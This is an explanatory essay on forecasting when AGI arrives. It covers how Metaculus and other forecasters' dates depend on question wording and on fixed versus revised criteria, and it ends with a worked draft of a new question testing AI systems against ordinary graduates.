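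The same post notes that a combined forecast may also move because different people are forecasting. Metaculus' weak AGI question added only 30 forecasters to its existing 1,645 between June and September 2025, though a few active users can have a disproportionate effect because recent forecasts get more weight. To avoid this, the post tracked individuals who had published at least two forecasts. Most of them moved their dates later during 2025, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier. The weak AGI median still drifted later in those months but stayed about two years away, as one would expect if growing optimism roughly offset the effect of time passing without weak AGI.

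A better way to look for a real change of opinion is to fix a date and ask how its probability has changed. In June 2025, forecasters gave a 75% chance of weak AGI by 4 December 2029. In the latest figures, they give the same chance by 1 November 2029, so their probability for the December date is now 75% or slightly higher. If they had learned only that weak AGI had not arrived by mid-September 2026, that probability should have fallen to 57%. This is because the June 2025 forecast put about 42% on arrival before mid-September 2026 and 33% on arrival between then and December 2029, and 33 is 57% of the remaining 58 points. Forecasters had therefore become considerably more optimistic over a period in which the median moved 16 months later and then ten months earlier.

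### Ability, testing and acceptance

A date from the weak AGI question depends on a system having the required abilities, somebody testing it or its developer vouching for it, and the resolver accepting the evidence.

Imagine a forecaster who is 90% sure that a capable system will exist by the end of 2027. She thinks there is a 60% chance that somebody will then test a system from that period and not a newer one, and an 80% chance that the resolver will accept the result. Her forecast for the end of 2027 should be:

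0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.432, or about 43%

Her median is later than 2027, although she has little doubt about the technology. A second forecaster who expects prompt testing and an easy ruling, but gives the ability itself only a 43% chance, would submit the same number. Metaculus publishes the combined date, so a reader can't tell which of them is more typical.

AI may change the economy later than the dates these questions produce. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) distinguish between when a capability first exists, when products use it, and when it measurably affects society. By their account, a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. American factories took two to four decades to show the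 productivity gains from electricity. AI may spread much faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months.

### The same forecasters on different definitions

Asking one group about several definitions shows how much the choice of definition matters. The Forecasting Research Institute did this in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Over four months, 169 participants made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. Eighty of them were "superforecasters", people with an excellent record on shorter-range questions.

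One question asked when a single system would pass four tests: a two-hour adversarial Turing test, questions from many fields of expertise, interview-level programming problems, and learning *Montezuma's Revenge* in 100 hours or less. Metaculus' stronger AGI question is similar, but has a model car task instead of the Atari game. The superforecasters' median for the four-test question was 2060.

Another question was when Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on superintelligence, would affirm that AGI existed. Superforecasters gave this a 20.5% chance by 2050 and a 74.8% chance by 2100. A straight line between those points reaches 50% in about 2077, 17 years later than their median for the four tests. The same calculation for the tournament's experts gives about 2056, ten years later than their median of 2046 for the tests. About 30 superforecasters answered each question, though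 not necessarily the same ones.

After the tournament, the organisers asked about the chance of AI cheap and capable enough to substitute fully for human labour, or of an equally profound transformation. Superforecasters gave this a 13% chance by 2070, although they had given even odds that a system would pass the four tests by 2060. The comparison is rough because more of them answered this survey and they had no incentive to be accurate. It still suggests that they did not expect a system that passed the tests to replace most workers soon afterwards.

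| Forecasters | What has to happen | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, October 2022 | One system passes the 2020 question's tests | 50% by 2028 |
| Metaculus, October 2022 | One system passes the stronger question's tests | 50% by 2040 |
| Tournament experts, October 2022 | One system passes the tournament's four tests | 50% by 2046 |
| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | One system passes the tournament's four tests | 50% by 2060 |
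| Tournament superforecasters, October 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | 20.5% by 2050, 74.8% by 2100 |
| Tournament superforecasters, after the tournament | AI fully substitutes for human labour, or has an equally profound effect | 13% by 2070 |
| Samotsvety, January 2023 | AI passes an adversarial Turing test against an unusually knowledgeable person | 31% by 2030, 63% by 2050 |

The forecast date depends at least as much on who is forecasting as on how the question defines AGI. Unlike the stronger Metaculus question, the tournament didn't require a robot to build anything. Superforecasters still expected a system to pass the tournament's tests 20 years later than Metaculus users expected one to pass the stronger question's tests.

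Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record on questions about politics and technology, forecast AGI's arrival in January 2023. Its definition required AI to pass an adversarial Turing test against someone who answers knowledge questions better than 95% of people and can consult experts. Eight members each gave the year by which they thought AGI had a 50% chance of arriving, and the average was 2041. That is 19 years earlier than the tournament superforecasters' median, but the two forecasts differed in more than their definitions. ChatGPT came out between them, and Samotsvety's members may have joined the exercise because they already took AI seriously.

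Samotsvety's members shared a definition, but their individual dates still ranged from 2034 to 2060. Samotsvety had told them to interpret the definition "in spirit" to avoid awkward edge cases, so some of that spread could come from members interpreting it differently. The choice of average also matters in such a small group, since the median of the eight dates is 2038 and the mean is 2041.

The tournament and Samotsvety did not use the same definition as Metaculus' stronger question. The tournament left out the robot, and Samotsvety left out everything except conversation. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by a careers charity, lists both as using the "same definition" as that question. A reader who relied on the review would attribute the whole gap between the groups' dates to differences between the forecasters.

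The superforecasters' 2060 date is also old, and is best treated as a record of opinion just before ChatGPT. Todd (2026) reports in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that superforecasters and the general public were the groups that most underestimated AI over the previous 18 months. Todd had argued for short timelines, so he has some interest in that conclusion, though he says his own forecasts were also too slow.

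### How much do definitions explain?

Sarma and colleagues conclude that differences in definition drive "some, but not all" of the disagreement about AGI dates. People with similar training who work in the same organisation and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions. The tournament and Samotsvety results fit this well.

The review gives the example of a 2023 survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" but 2116 for "full automation of labor", 69 years later. It isn't obvious that the definitions justify such a gap. 80,000 Hours points out that occupations are bundles of tasks, so a machine that is better at every task should be able to do every job. Perhaps the researchers expected people to keep some jobs anyway, such as the priesthood, or perhaps they hadn't thought carefully about how their two answers fitted together.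 Part of the gap may therefore come from the wording of the questions rather than from a considered belief.

Definitions also change as people repeat them. The review by Sarma and colleagues describes high-level machine intelligence in one place as machines outperforming humans at every task, and in another as machines doing most professions as well as a typical human, which is a far lower standard. Language models drafted most of the review and the researchers checked it, but human writers make this kind of mistake too, as the 80,000 Hours summary shows.

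Sarma and colleagues also argue that forecasting platforms probably give earlier dates than expert surveys because a resolvable question needs a narrow target, and narrow targets are easier to reach. This is plausible for the weak AGI question, whose criteria a system could meet without being able to hold a job. But precise criteria can also make a date later, because one hard test, or the lack of anyone to run it, can delay the whole question. 80,000 Hours considers the stronger question too strict because it includes robotics, where progress has been slower, and too lenient because it doesn't require long projects or original scientific ideas.

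Some published dates come with no definition of AGI. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, asks how anyone could score the last prediction in the *State of AI Report 2026*, which consists of the words "AGI 2027". Lee contrasts it with a Forecasting Research Institute panel that put AGI at 2050. The panel's definition required AI to outperform the top 10% of professionals at 90% of non-physical work, for no more than five times the cost of a person. The 23-year gap between these dates can't measure a disagreement, because the first date has no definition to compare with the panel's.

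### Do forecasters read the fine print?

All these comparisons depend on forecasters answering the question as written. When a commenter questioned this in 2020, another replied that most Metaculus users were probably used to checking how a question's criteria differ from its intent, but nobody appears to have surveyed users to find out.

On the Metaculus page for Anthony's question, users can suggest and vote on factors that would make the event come earlier or later. In late October 2025, the page displayed five. The most popular was a Chinese war with Taiwan, with 27 votes, followed by a joke about an AI becoming a student at an arts university in Vienna, with 22. Two more were about electricity, chips and computing contracts, and one was about agents that can reliably complete long chains of steps. None mentioned the Loebner Prize, the Atari game or who would run the tests. This suggests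 that users were thinking about AI progress in general, though it is weak evidence because voting on a factor takes less effort than making a forecast.

If some forecasters answer the question's title and others answer its criteria, the combined date can mislead readers about both. Suppose half of them read the criteria and give a 60% chance by 2028, while the other half picture something more like a human colleague and give 20%. The average is 40%, which matches neither group's forecast.

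The two ideas can lead to very different forecasts. In June 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 25% chance of weak AGI by 11 November. Around the same time, Manifold traders gave a 3% chance of AGI before 2027, in a market that relies on a general description of humanlike ability instead of tests. Different people made the two forecasts, and the Manifold traders may have expected cautious moderators. Still, a journalist who described both as "the chance of AGI this year" would give readers two figures that differ by a factor of eight.

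### How to quote a forecast date

1. **Name the question.** "Metaculus predicts AGI" could refer to either question. Sarma and colleagues describe a fall from about 2070 in 2020 to 2033 in early 2026, which fits the stronger question. The weak question started at about 2050 and stood at 2028.
2. **Say what has to happen.** One clause listing the tests is enough to stop most readers from imagining a machine that can do any job.
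3. **Give the date of the forecast as well as the date it predicts.** If the forecast is old and one of its quartiles has passed, say so, because forecasters may have moved since.
4. **Call the date a median and give the range.** A median is not the most likely date, and it is not an average. In September 2025, forecasters put 2.2% of their probability after the year 2200, which by itself would make an average date nearly four years later.
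5. **Compare like with like.** Use the same question at both times, and compare the probability of a fixed date if the figures are available. If only medians are available, work out how far waiting would have moved them before reporting that forecasters have changed their minds.

A writer following these steps could report the latest figure for the weak AGI question like this: "Between late July and late October 2026, about 1,800 Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that, by 3 September 2027, someone would publicly describe a single AI system able to pass four tests: a Turing test, a pronoun test, a school mathematics exam and an Atari game. They gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 23 September 2026, and a 25% chance that it would happen after 1 November 2029 or not at all."

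## Keeping the criteria fixed or changing them

Readers can compare a 2020 forecast of weak AGI with a 2026 one only if both are about the same event, which is a strong reason to keep a question's criteria fixed. But the criteria may turn out to measure something other than what their author intended. If someone changes them after a system has passed or nearly passed, others will accuse that person of moving the goalposts. The accusation is sometimes fair, but the change can also correct a real mistake.

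### The case for fixed criteria

Suppose two people forecast whether an AI system will pass a certain test by the end of 2026. Ana says 80% and Ben says 20%. A system passes, so Ana's log score is ln(0.8), or −0.22, and Ben's is ln(0.2), or −1.61. If the forecasting site then decides that the test was too easy and resolves the question No, the two scores swap and Ben's becomes the better one. A site that can change the criteria afterwards can therefore determine who scores better, even though neither AI nor the forecasts have changed.

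Metaculus' *Comparing forecasting track records for AI benchmarking* argues for committing to a scoring method in advance because, once the results are in, people can usually find one that gives the answer they want. People would face the same temptation with resolution criteria. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* considers the 2020 question "resolved in spirit" but still accepts that criteria have to be precise to treat forecasters fairly.

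The mere possibility of a change also distorts forecasts. If Ana thinks there is an 80% chance that a system will pass and a 25% chance that the site will respond by raising the bar, her honest forecast is:

0.8 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.6, or 60%

Readers would take the 60% for her opinion of AI, when part of it is her opinion of the site's staff.

Keeping the criteria fixed makes it possible to compare forecasts over time. The community median for weak AGI fell from about 2050 in early 2020 to September 2027 in the latest figures. This is evidence of growing optimism only because the four tests stayed nearly the same. If Metaculus had swapped the Atari game for a harder task in 2023, the median could have moved later even as forecasters became more impressed with AI.

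Criteria can drift in meaning even when their wording stays the same, though less than when people keep rewriting them. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) proposes five criteria for judging whether a definition of AGI can settle a public dispute. One is whether people interpret the same rule comparably over time. For example, the word "learn" in the Atari criterion became harder to apply once a model could have read a guide to the game.

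The last premise is that nobody can be shown wrong if the standard is revised after every success. Someone who predicted in 2020 that no machine would pass a Turing test this decade could dismiss GPT-4.5's result because the chats lasted five minutes. If a system then passed an hour-long test, they could ask for expert judges, and after that for a live phone call. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a commentary in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) make this complaint about sceptics of AI, writing that "hypotheses that retreat before each new success" amount to "a dogmatic commitment to perpetual scepticism".

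Enthusiasts can also change the criteria, by lowering them. A company that promised AGI by 2026 could claim success by redefining AGI to match a system it released that year. If the criteria are fixed, enthusiasts and skeptics are both judged by the definition in place when they made their predictions.

These arguments are convincing if the aim is to score forecasters. But they support keeping a bad test as much as a good one, and most readers of the 2020 question want to learn about weak AGI rather than who best predicted AI performance on an Atari game.

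### How a test can stop measuring general ability

According to Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI?*, many people once thought that only a generally intelligent machine could play chess at the highest level. Douglas Hofstadter predicted in his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach* that a program able to beat anyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. He imagined it getting bored with chess and asking to talk about poetry. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov.

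That result helped popularize the term AGI. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told Scientific American that some researchers, frustrated by projects such as Deep Blue, adopted the term to return to the field's original goal of broadly capable machines. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI at the time, remembers it as a pejorative. She thinks it dismissed everyone working on narrower problems, although some of that work, including work on games, later helped AI advance.

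It was reasonable to raise the bar after Deep Blue, and some arithmetic shows why. Suppose an observer initially gives a system a 10% chance of being generally capable. They expect a general system to pass a test 90% of the time and a narrow one to pass 5% of the time. If the system passes, the chance that it is general becomes:

(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.67, or 67%

Now suppose engineers discover a specialised method that lets narrow systems pass 80% of the time:

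(0.10 × 0.90) / (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.80) = 0.11, or 11%

The test is the same, but passing it now tells the observer almost nothing.

Whenever a system passes the test, anyone can claim that narrow systems turned out to be better at it than expected. The claim needs independent support, such as an account of how the system works or evidence that it fails at something people with the same score find easy, both of which were available for Deep Blue.

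The evidence about language models is more mixed. Mitchell argues that a machine can't necessarily do what a person with the same exam score can, because popular exams don't separate flexible ability from repeating training data. Early in the year, Ajeya Cotra (2026) wrote in the newsletter *Planned Obsolescence* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, which some people were then calling an AGI, still couldn't run a vending machine at a profit. But these models did well on many tasks that nobody had used as a test, which Deep Blue never could.

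The bar for AGI has moved down as well as up. Minsky's 1970 description included greasing a car. Mitchell says that when it became obvious that robots would keep struggling with laundry and doorknobs, common definitions dropped physical tasks and came to cover only what a person could do at a computer with an internet connection. Someone who thinks physical skill has little to do with intelligence would call this a correction, but the change came after machines had failed to meet the old standard. In September 2026, Musser wrote in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* that the meaning of AGI had "slipped".

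### Telling a correction from an evasion

Four questions help to separate the two:

1. Did people publish the new standard before seeing the results it would judge?
2. Does it apply to every system, including those they like?
3. Does it say what would now be enough?
4. Does the old result stay on the record under the old standard?

The first question is about the next set of results, not the set that prompted the change. People usually discover a test's flaws when something passes it in an unexpected way, so a rule against revising a test after a surprise would forbid nearly all corrections.

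ARC-AGI's designers released a second version of the puzzles after systems had beaten the first with enormous amounts of computation. Aguilera Briones calls their approach exemplary because they gave the new version its own number, justified it in public and applied it only to later attempts. Even so, nobody can directly compare scores on the two versions.

The third question is the hardest for a sceptic. According to AGI Society, ARC Prize warns that even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would not prove that a system is an AGI. This warning is fair from an organisation that says it is measuring progress, but less satisfactory from someone who denies that AGI exists and answers each success by pointing to the next benchmark. Such a sceptic should say which result would change their mind, as Marcus and Brundage did when they proposed eight successes out of ten tasks.

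The four questions cover only how someone changed the standard, so a new standard can satisfy all four and still be a poor test. Someone could also honestly raise the standard five times, and by the fifth time, others could reasonably suspect that this person doesn't know what general intelligence would look like.

### What Metaculus changed in the 2020 question

Metaculus has made at least two notable edits to the 2020 weak AGI question. The first replaced "artificial general intelligence" in the title with "weakly general". The title still had the old wording in October 2020, and the new title appears in Lifeboat Foundation's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2023), posted that January, so Metaculus made the change within those 27 months.

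Forecasters who had read the criteria were unaffected, because the four tests were the same, but those who had relied on the title were at a disadvantage. For example, someone who had pictured a machine that could do any job and forecast 2070 now had that date attached to a much easier milestone until they noticed and changed it.

The new title could also have lowered the median without any change of opinion about AI, but it probably explains little of the drop. The median fell from October 2042 to 2028 between early 2022 and the end of October 2022, and the title changed during that period. Over the same months, the median for the stronger AGI question, which never had "weakly" added to its title, fell even further, from mid-2057 to 2040.

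The second edit changed the criteria themselves by deleting the requirement that the training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. Our World in Data's copy from March 2023 still included this limit, and forecasters were still quoting it in mid-2024. No exact date or explanation for the deletion has been found, but it evidently came after GPT-4 had scored above the SAT pass mark.

Deleting a requirement can only make the recorded date earlier or leave it unchanged, so the deletion favored forecasters who had predicted an early date over those who had predicted a late one. Forecasters who had read the text most carefully were the most likely to lose. In 2023, such a reader might have reasoned that AI companies train on huge amounts of internet text, that this text must include more than ten SAT exams, and that no company would remove them to settle a forecasting question. The limit on SAT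 exams could have kept the question open for decades.

Suppose this reader gave a 10% chance of weak AGI by 2030, but would have given 60% without the limit. If a system qualifies by then, the log score for a yes-or-no version of her forecast is ln(0.1), or −2.30, instead of ln(0.6), or −0.51. She could change her forecast after the edit, but Metaculus also scores her forecasts from the years before it. The points hardly matter on a question that runs until 2200. The larger problem is that her old forecasts now look pessimistic about AI, although they were low because she read the rules accurately.

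The limit was almost impossible to enforce, which was a good reason to delete it. But it had a purpose, because a student can reach 600 after a few practice exams, and a system that needs thousands has shown less ability to learn from examples. Metaculus could have kept the limit and opened a second question without it, so that people could forecast each version separately.

| Change | Public before the results it judges? | Same for every system? | Says what is enough? | Old standard still on record? |
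|---|---|---|---|---|
| New title for the 2020 question | Yes | Yes | Yes: the same four tests | In copies by other people |
| Deletion of the SAT limit | Partly: after GPT-4's SAT score, but before any system had met all the criteria | Yes | Yes: the same score from page images | In copies by other people |
| Second version of ARC-AGI | Yes | Yes | For the benchmark, but not for AGI | Yes, as a separate version |
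| Dropping physical tasks from AGI | No: robots had already failed at them | Yes | No | In older definitions |

Judged by these questions, neither Metaculus edit looks like an evasion. Deleting the SAT limit was a defensible correction, but the way Metaculus made it was unfair to some forecasters.

### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI exists

In their February 2026 commentary in Nature, Chen and colleagues (two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist) start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their conclusion that "by reasonable standards" systems with general intelligence already exist. Their first evidence comes from the Turing test, which they describe as a test of whether machines could pass as human to "unaware humans". Metaculus'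 administrators want well-informed judges, so a system could meet the commentary's standard for conversation and fail the one in the 2020 question.

Their complaint about retreating hypotheses is fair only if the same people accepted the earlier standard, and many sceptics never did. François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, defined intelligence in 2019 as how efficiently a system learns new skills, so he is being consistent when he discounts an exam score in 2026. When a system passes a test, the people who believed in that test tend to stop arguing while the others continue, so sceptics as a group seem to change their standard even if no individual has.

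The commentary's definition has its own weaknesses. The phrase "almost all" tasks is too vague for a resolver, who would need a list of tasks and a pass mark. It also makes the claim hard to refute, because a defender can treat any failure, such as the one with the vending machine, as one of the few exceptions.

A commenter on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (2026) objects to defining intelligence by performance. In principle, a look-up table with a suitable reply to every possible input could handle any task, yet nobody would call it intelligent. This is a good reason not to treat passing a test as the *meaning* of intelligence. It is a much weaker reason to doubt a particular system, because such a table would usually be impossible to build. A judge who types just 100 words from a vocabulary of 1,000 could enter any of 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, sequences, while the observable universe contains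 roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. A table of answers to the WinoGrande test, however, needs only 1,767 entries. The objection is therefore a practical concern for a short exam whose answers have leaked, but not for a long conversation.

Aguilera Briones approached the dispute differently in June 2026, by checking one claim against several definitions. The claim was that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. It is a simplified version of an argument that people often make, and Aguilera Briones doesn't attribute it to anyone in particular. The verdicts use evidence about systems from 2024 and 2025:

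| What the definition measures | Example | Verdict on the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Performance on tasks | Doing better than people at "most" cognitive tasks | Can succeed, if others accept the choice of tasks |
| Replacing workers | OpenAI's charter | Undecided without evidence from the labour market |
| Position on a scale | Google DeepMind's levels | Fails: the systems were "Emerging", below "Competent" |
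| A full profile of mental abilities | Tests adapted from human psychology | Fails: the systems had very poor long-term memory |
| Learning unfamiliar tasks | ARC-AGI | Fails: the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% |

The first and fourth definitions can both use a "well-educated adult" as the standard and still give different results for the same system. One lets a system qualify by beating that adult on a chosen set of tasks, while the other requires it to match the adult across ten areas of ability. Someone who calls a system "better than an educated adult" without specifying the definition can rely on the easier test while making the system sound more capable than that test shows.

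Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did all the scoring alone, so other people might rate them differently. Some of the evidence is also out of date. The ARC-AGI verdict depends on a score from the second version of the puzzles, and GPT-6 Astra has since done far better on the third with either harness. If the verdict changes for that reason, the systems will have improved while the definition stayed the same.

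Defenders of the claim can reply that the people using strict definitions are the ones changing the criteria. They can ask why a system that can do most of an educated person's job should also need humanlike memory or skill at artificial puzzles. Aguilera Briones accepts that this reply has force, but treats it as an argument about which definition to adopt, and holds that people should have that argument openly before anyone announces a conclusion.

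In September, AGI Society compared Astra against many older tests instead of choosing a single definition. These include the Lovelace Test, in which a machine must create something its designers can't explain, and the Nilsson Employment Test. Most of the tests are much older than Astra, so nobody could have designed them to favour or exclude it.

But a long list of old tests still leaves people free to emphasise the ones that suit them. Astra scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of very difficult mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. Nobody had set a pass mark for AGI on either. The comparison also relies on earlier GPT models for its Turing test evidence, which wouldn't satisfy a question that requires a single system. AGI Society makes a similar point about OpenAI's proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns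 the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model produced the proposed proof and Astra then formalised and checked it, so finding the proof isn't evidence of Astra's abilities.

More evidence may not end the dispute. Aguilera Briones compares AGI to what the philosopher W. B. Gallie called essentially contested concepts, such as those in art and politics. People keep disagreeing about how to apply such concepts because the words both describe something and express approval of it. If AGI is like that, a forecasting site that waits for agreement before resolving a question may wait indefinitely.

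### Settling the old question and opening a new one

When a test is flawed, Metaculus can resolve the existing question as written, explain what the result does and doesn't show, and put any better test in a new question. This avoids both defending the flawed test and rewriting it. Metaculus did something similar in August 2020, when it opened the stronger AGI question seven months after the first one and left both running. Forecasters kept their existing predictions, and readers could compare the forecast dates for the two questions.

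A new question can also measure something entirely different. Cotra thinks the term AGI "practically begs to be watered down" and proposes the milestone of a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a group of AI systems with enough chips, factories and robots to keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. Cotra considers this more likely than not within ten years, and expects many people who say AGI has already arrived to find that prediction absurd. Asking about the milestone therefore reveals a disagreement that is easy to miss when people just say "AGI". Such a question would be difficult to resolve because nobody can run the test. Cotra also expects a period in which people still do a few jobs in the supply chain and it is unclear whether the AI systems could manage without them.

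Another approach is to ask in a separate question whether the old one measured the right thing. The creator of the Manifold market on whether Metaculus' stronger question is too weak worried that a "rigid model", unable to develop truly new abilities for itself, might still satisfy the criteria. The market resolves only after the Metaculus question does. Metaculus can then apply its criteria as written without claiming they were perfect, and the market will publicly record whether the result matched the idea. However, this particular market depends on one person's feelings about the winning system.

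Some sites instead reserve the right to change a live question. Manifold's market on a high-quality Turing test, which has about 1,100 traders, labels its criteria a draft that "may be updated to better match the spirit of the question". This warning is fairer than a silent edit, but traders still have to guess how the criteria will change as well as how AI will develop.

Strictly applying the original wording also has drawbacks. If a system meets the 2020 criteria, news outlets will report that weak AGI has arrived, even if most researchers think the tests are obsolete. A successor question would start with no forecasting history and few forecasters, as the 2020 question did.

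Metaculus can reduce the second problem by opening the successor while the old question is still open. The same people can then answer both, and the gap between their dates will show how much the new definition matters. Later readers could use that gap to connect the old series of forecasts to the new one. The latest median forecast has the old question resolving in less than a year, after which this comparison won't be possible.

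The case for fixed criteria is weaker outside forecasting. A regulator that uses a definition of AGI to trigger safety rules doesn't have to score forecasts, and may prefer a standard it can tighten quickly, even if that causes some false alarms. It would still need to tell companies about each change before applying it.

A forecasting site can clarify its criteria while keeping them fixed. Metaculus could rule on whether a room first entered on level 2 of *Montezuma's Revenge* counts towards the 24, or whether a model that has read a guide can still "learn" the game. It would have been best to do this before anyone had a result that depended on the answer. Now that Joey Krug has published Astra's run, either ruling could help some forecasters and hurt others.

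## Writing a new question: a worked draft

Whoever writes a new weak AGI question can settle such points before any system's result depends on them. The draft below is an illustration, and no forecasting platform has opened it. Forecasters would predict when a single system will match ordinary graduates in text, with images and in live speech. The draft borrows from two published ways of defining AGI.

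### Ten abilities and one percentage

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI with at least the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of human test results to divide intelligence into broad abilities. They chose ten abilities, made each worth 10% of the total score, and listed tasks for each. A system that can do all the tasks scores 100% and counts as AGI.

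| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

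In August 2026, the project page of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only these two models, and no score for a newer one has been found. In *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025), Adam Khoja, who helped write the definition, gives a 50% chance that a company will release a model scoring above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. He later wrote that newer models had made him more confident in this forecast.

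The framework gives a question writer a ready-made list of abilities, some with pass marks. For example, a system must get fewer than 5.83% of words wrong when it transcribes clear speech, and score above 80% on SPACE, a test of spatial reasoning. But for live conversation, the framework requires only that the system avoid "long delays or excessive interruptions", without setting a limit for either. Hendrycks and colleagues expect people to do the grading themselves, and they accept that graders may reach different totals.

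That is risky for a question with a single cut-off. Manifold's *Which events will happen before AGI is released (Hendrycks definition >95%)?* requires a score above 95%, either from Hendrycks and colleagues or from a third party with comparable grading. Its description gives GPT-5's score as 58%, one point higher than the published table. A discrepancy of that size could decide the market if a system scored close to 95%.

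A high total can also hide a serious weakness. Natural-sounding speech and fluent conversation are worth only 3% together, so a system could score 97% with neither. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every domain, and recalculates the scores with different kinds of average. One of these, the geometric mean, is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, so GPT-5's zero for long-term memory storage would make its overall score zero. The draft sets a separate pass mark for each test so that high scores on some tests can't hide a failure on another.

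### Giving people and machines the same time

In 2023 the AI researcher Richard Ngo suggested treating AGI as a scale instead of a single threshold. A system is a "t-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-second AGI would recognise objects in pictures. A one-minute AGI would answer questions about a short passage or video, and a one-hour AGI would write short articles and learn the rules of new games. Ngo thought the systems of 2023 were one-second AGIs, close to being one-minute AGIs, and a couple of years away from being one-hour AGIs.

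The scale gives a question writer a time limit for every task and an obvious way to make a later question harder. It doesn't specify which tasks to use or how many count as "most". Ngo also chose not to consider how much computing a system may use, expecting that a system able to do a task at all would usually need little.

Ngo chose experts because most people have hardly any experience of most tasks, so beating "most humans" at programming means little. Todd similarly notes in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists, not randomly selected people. A weak AGI question is about ordinary ability, so the draft keeps Ngo's time limits but compares the system with graduates. For a fair comparison, each task must include all the specialist information it requires.

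### How often questions go wrong

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, had AI agents write 1,499 forecasting questions about the last months of 2025 and resolve them in January 2026. An expert forecaster then resolved a random sample of 100 by hand. Three of these needed annulling. The agents had resolved four wrongly, including two of the three that they should have annulled. The published rates are slightly higher than 3% and 4% because the researchers used a statistical method that, in effect, adds one success and one failure to the sample:

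questions that need annulling = (3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%

wrong resolutions = (4 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 4.9%

In a separate check, expert forecasters rejected 12 of 149 questions, or 8.1%, as ambiguous or otherwise flawed. The researchers compare their 3.9% with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus. But the 95% interval for their figure runs from 1.1% to 8.4%, so the agents may be no better than Metaculus' human authors. Most of the questions were about policy, markets or other news, with deadlines less than three months away. Questions about general ability that stay open for years would presumably go wrong more often.

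All three questions that had to be annulled lacked data. A US government shutdown had stopped the collection of one figure, and the sources named in the other two questions never published the required data.

The researchers' instructions to the agents also work as a checklist for a human author:

1. Does the question define every important term?
2. Does it give a start date, an end date and a time zone?
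3. Does each threshold make clear whether an exact tie counts?
4. Could a technicality settle the question against its spirit?
5. Would ten people who read the question and its source agree on the answer?
6. Will the source almost certainly exist, and will the resolver have access to it?
7. Could a person find the answer in about ten minutes?
8. Does the question test a single proposition?

The draft passes the seventh check only if somebody else runs the tests and publishes the scores. It fails the eighth because it combines three tests, which is the main reason to add companion questions.

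### The draft

The proposed wording is in italics, followed by the reason for it.

The draft question's title is *When will one AI system first match ordinary graduates in text, image and phone-call tests?* It leaves out "AGI" so that people who read only the title don't imagine a machine that can do any job.

**Purpose.** *This question is meant to establish when a general-purpose AI system can do short, unfamiliar tasks about as well as an ordinary adult with a university degree. The resolvers will use this purpose to interpret unclear wording, but not to override clear wording.* Forecasters can then rely on the text, and the resolvers have some guidance for cases it doesn't cover.

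**System.** *The system must be one version of a model, with the same weights in all three tests, that any customer can buy access to when testing starts. It may use general tools such as a calculator or a search engine, but no human help.* Because the tester buys the same product as everyone else, the developer can't supply a version tuned for the tests.

**Text test.** *The test has 100 new tasks, such as learning an invented game or turning notes into an article, each with a one-hour limit. Three graduates attempt each task with the same kinds of tools. Three graders mark every answer acceptable or unacceptable without knowing who wrote it, and the majority decides.* The tasks follow Ngo's description of a one-hour AGI. The system doesn't have to pretend to be human, so it can be honest without losing marks.

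**Image test.** *The test has 100 new questions about photographs and diagrams, such as counting half-hidden objects or tracing a route through a maze, with a limit of one minute each. Thirty graduates answer all of them. Three checkers must agree on the correct answer to each question before testing.* New pictures can't be in a model's training data. Hendrycks and colleagues also test whether a system can generate images and video, but the draft omits this because few graduates could produce a video on request.

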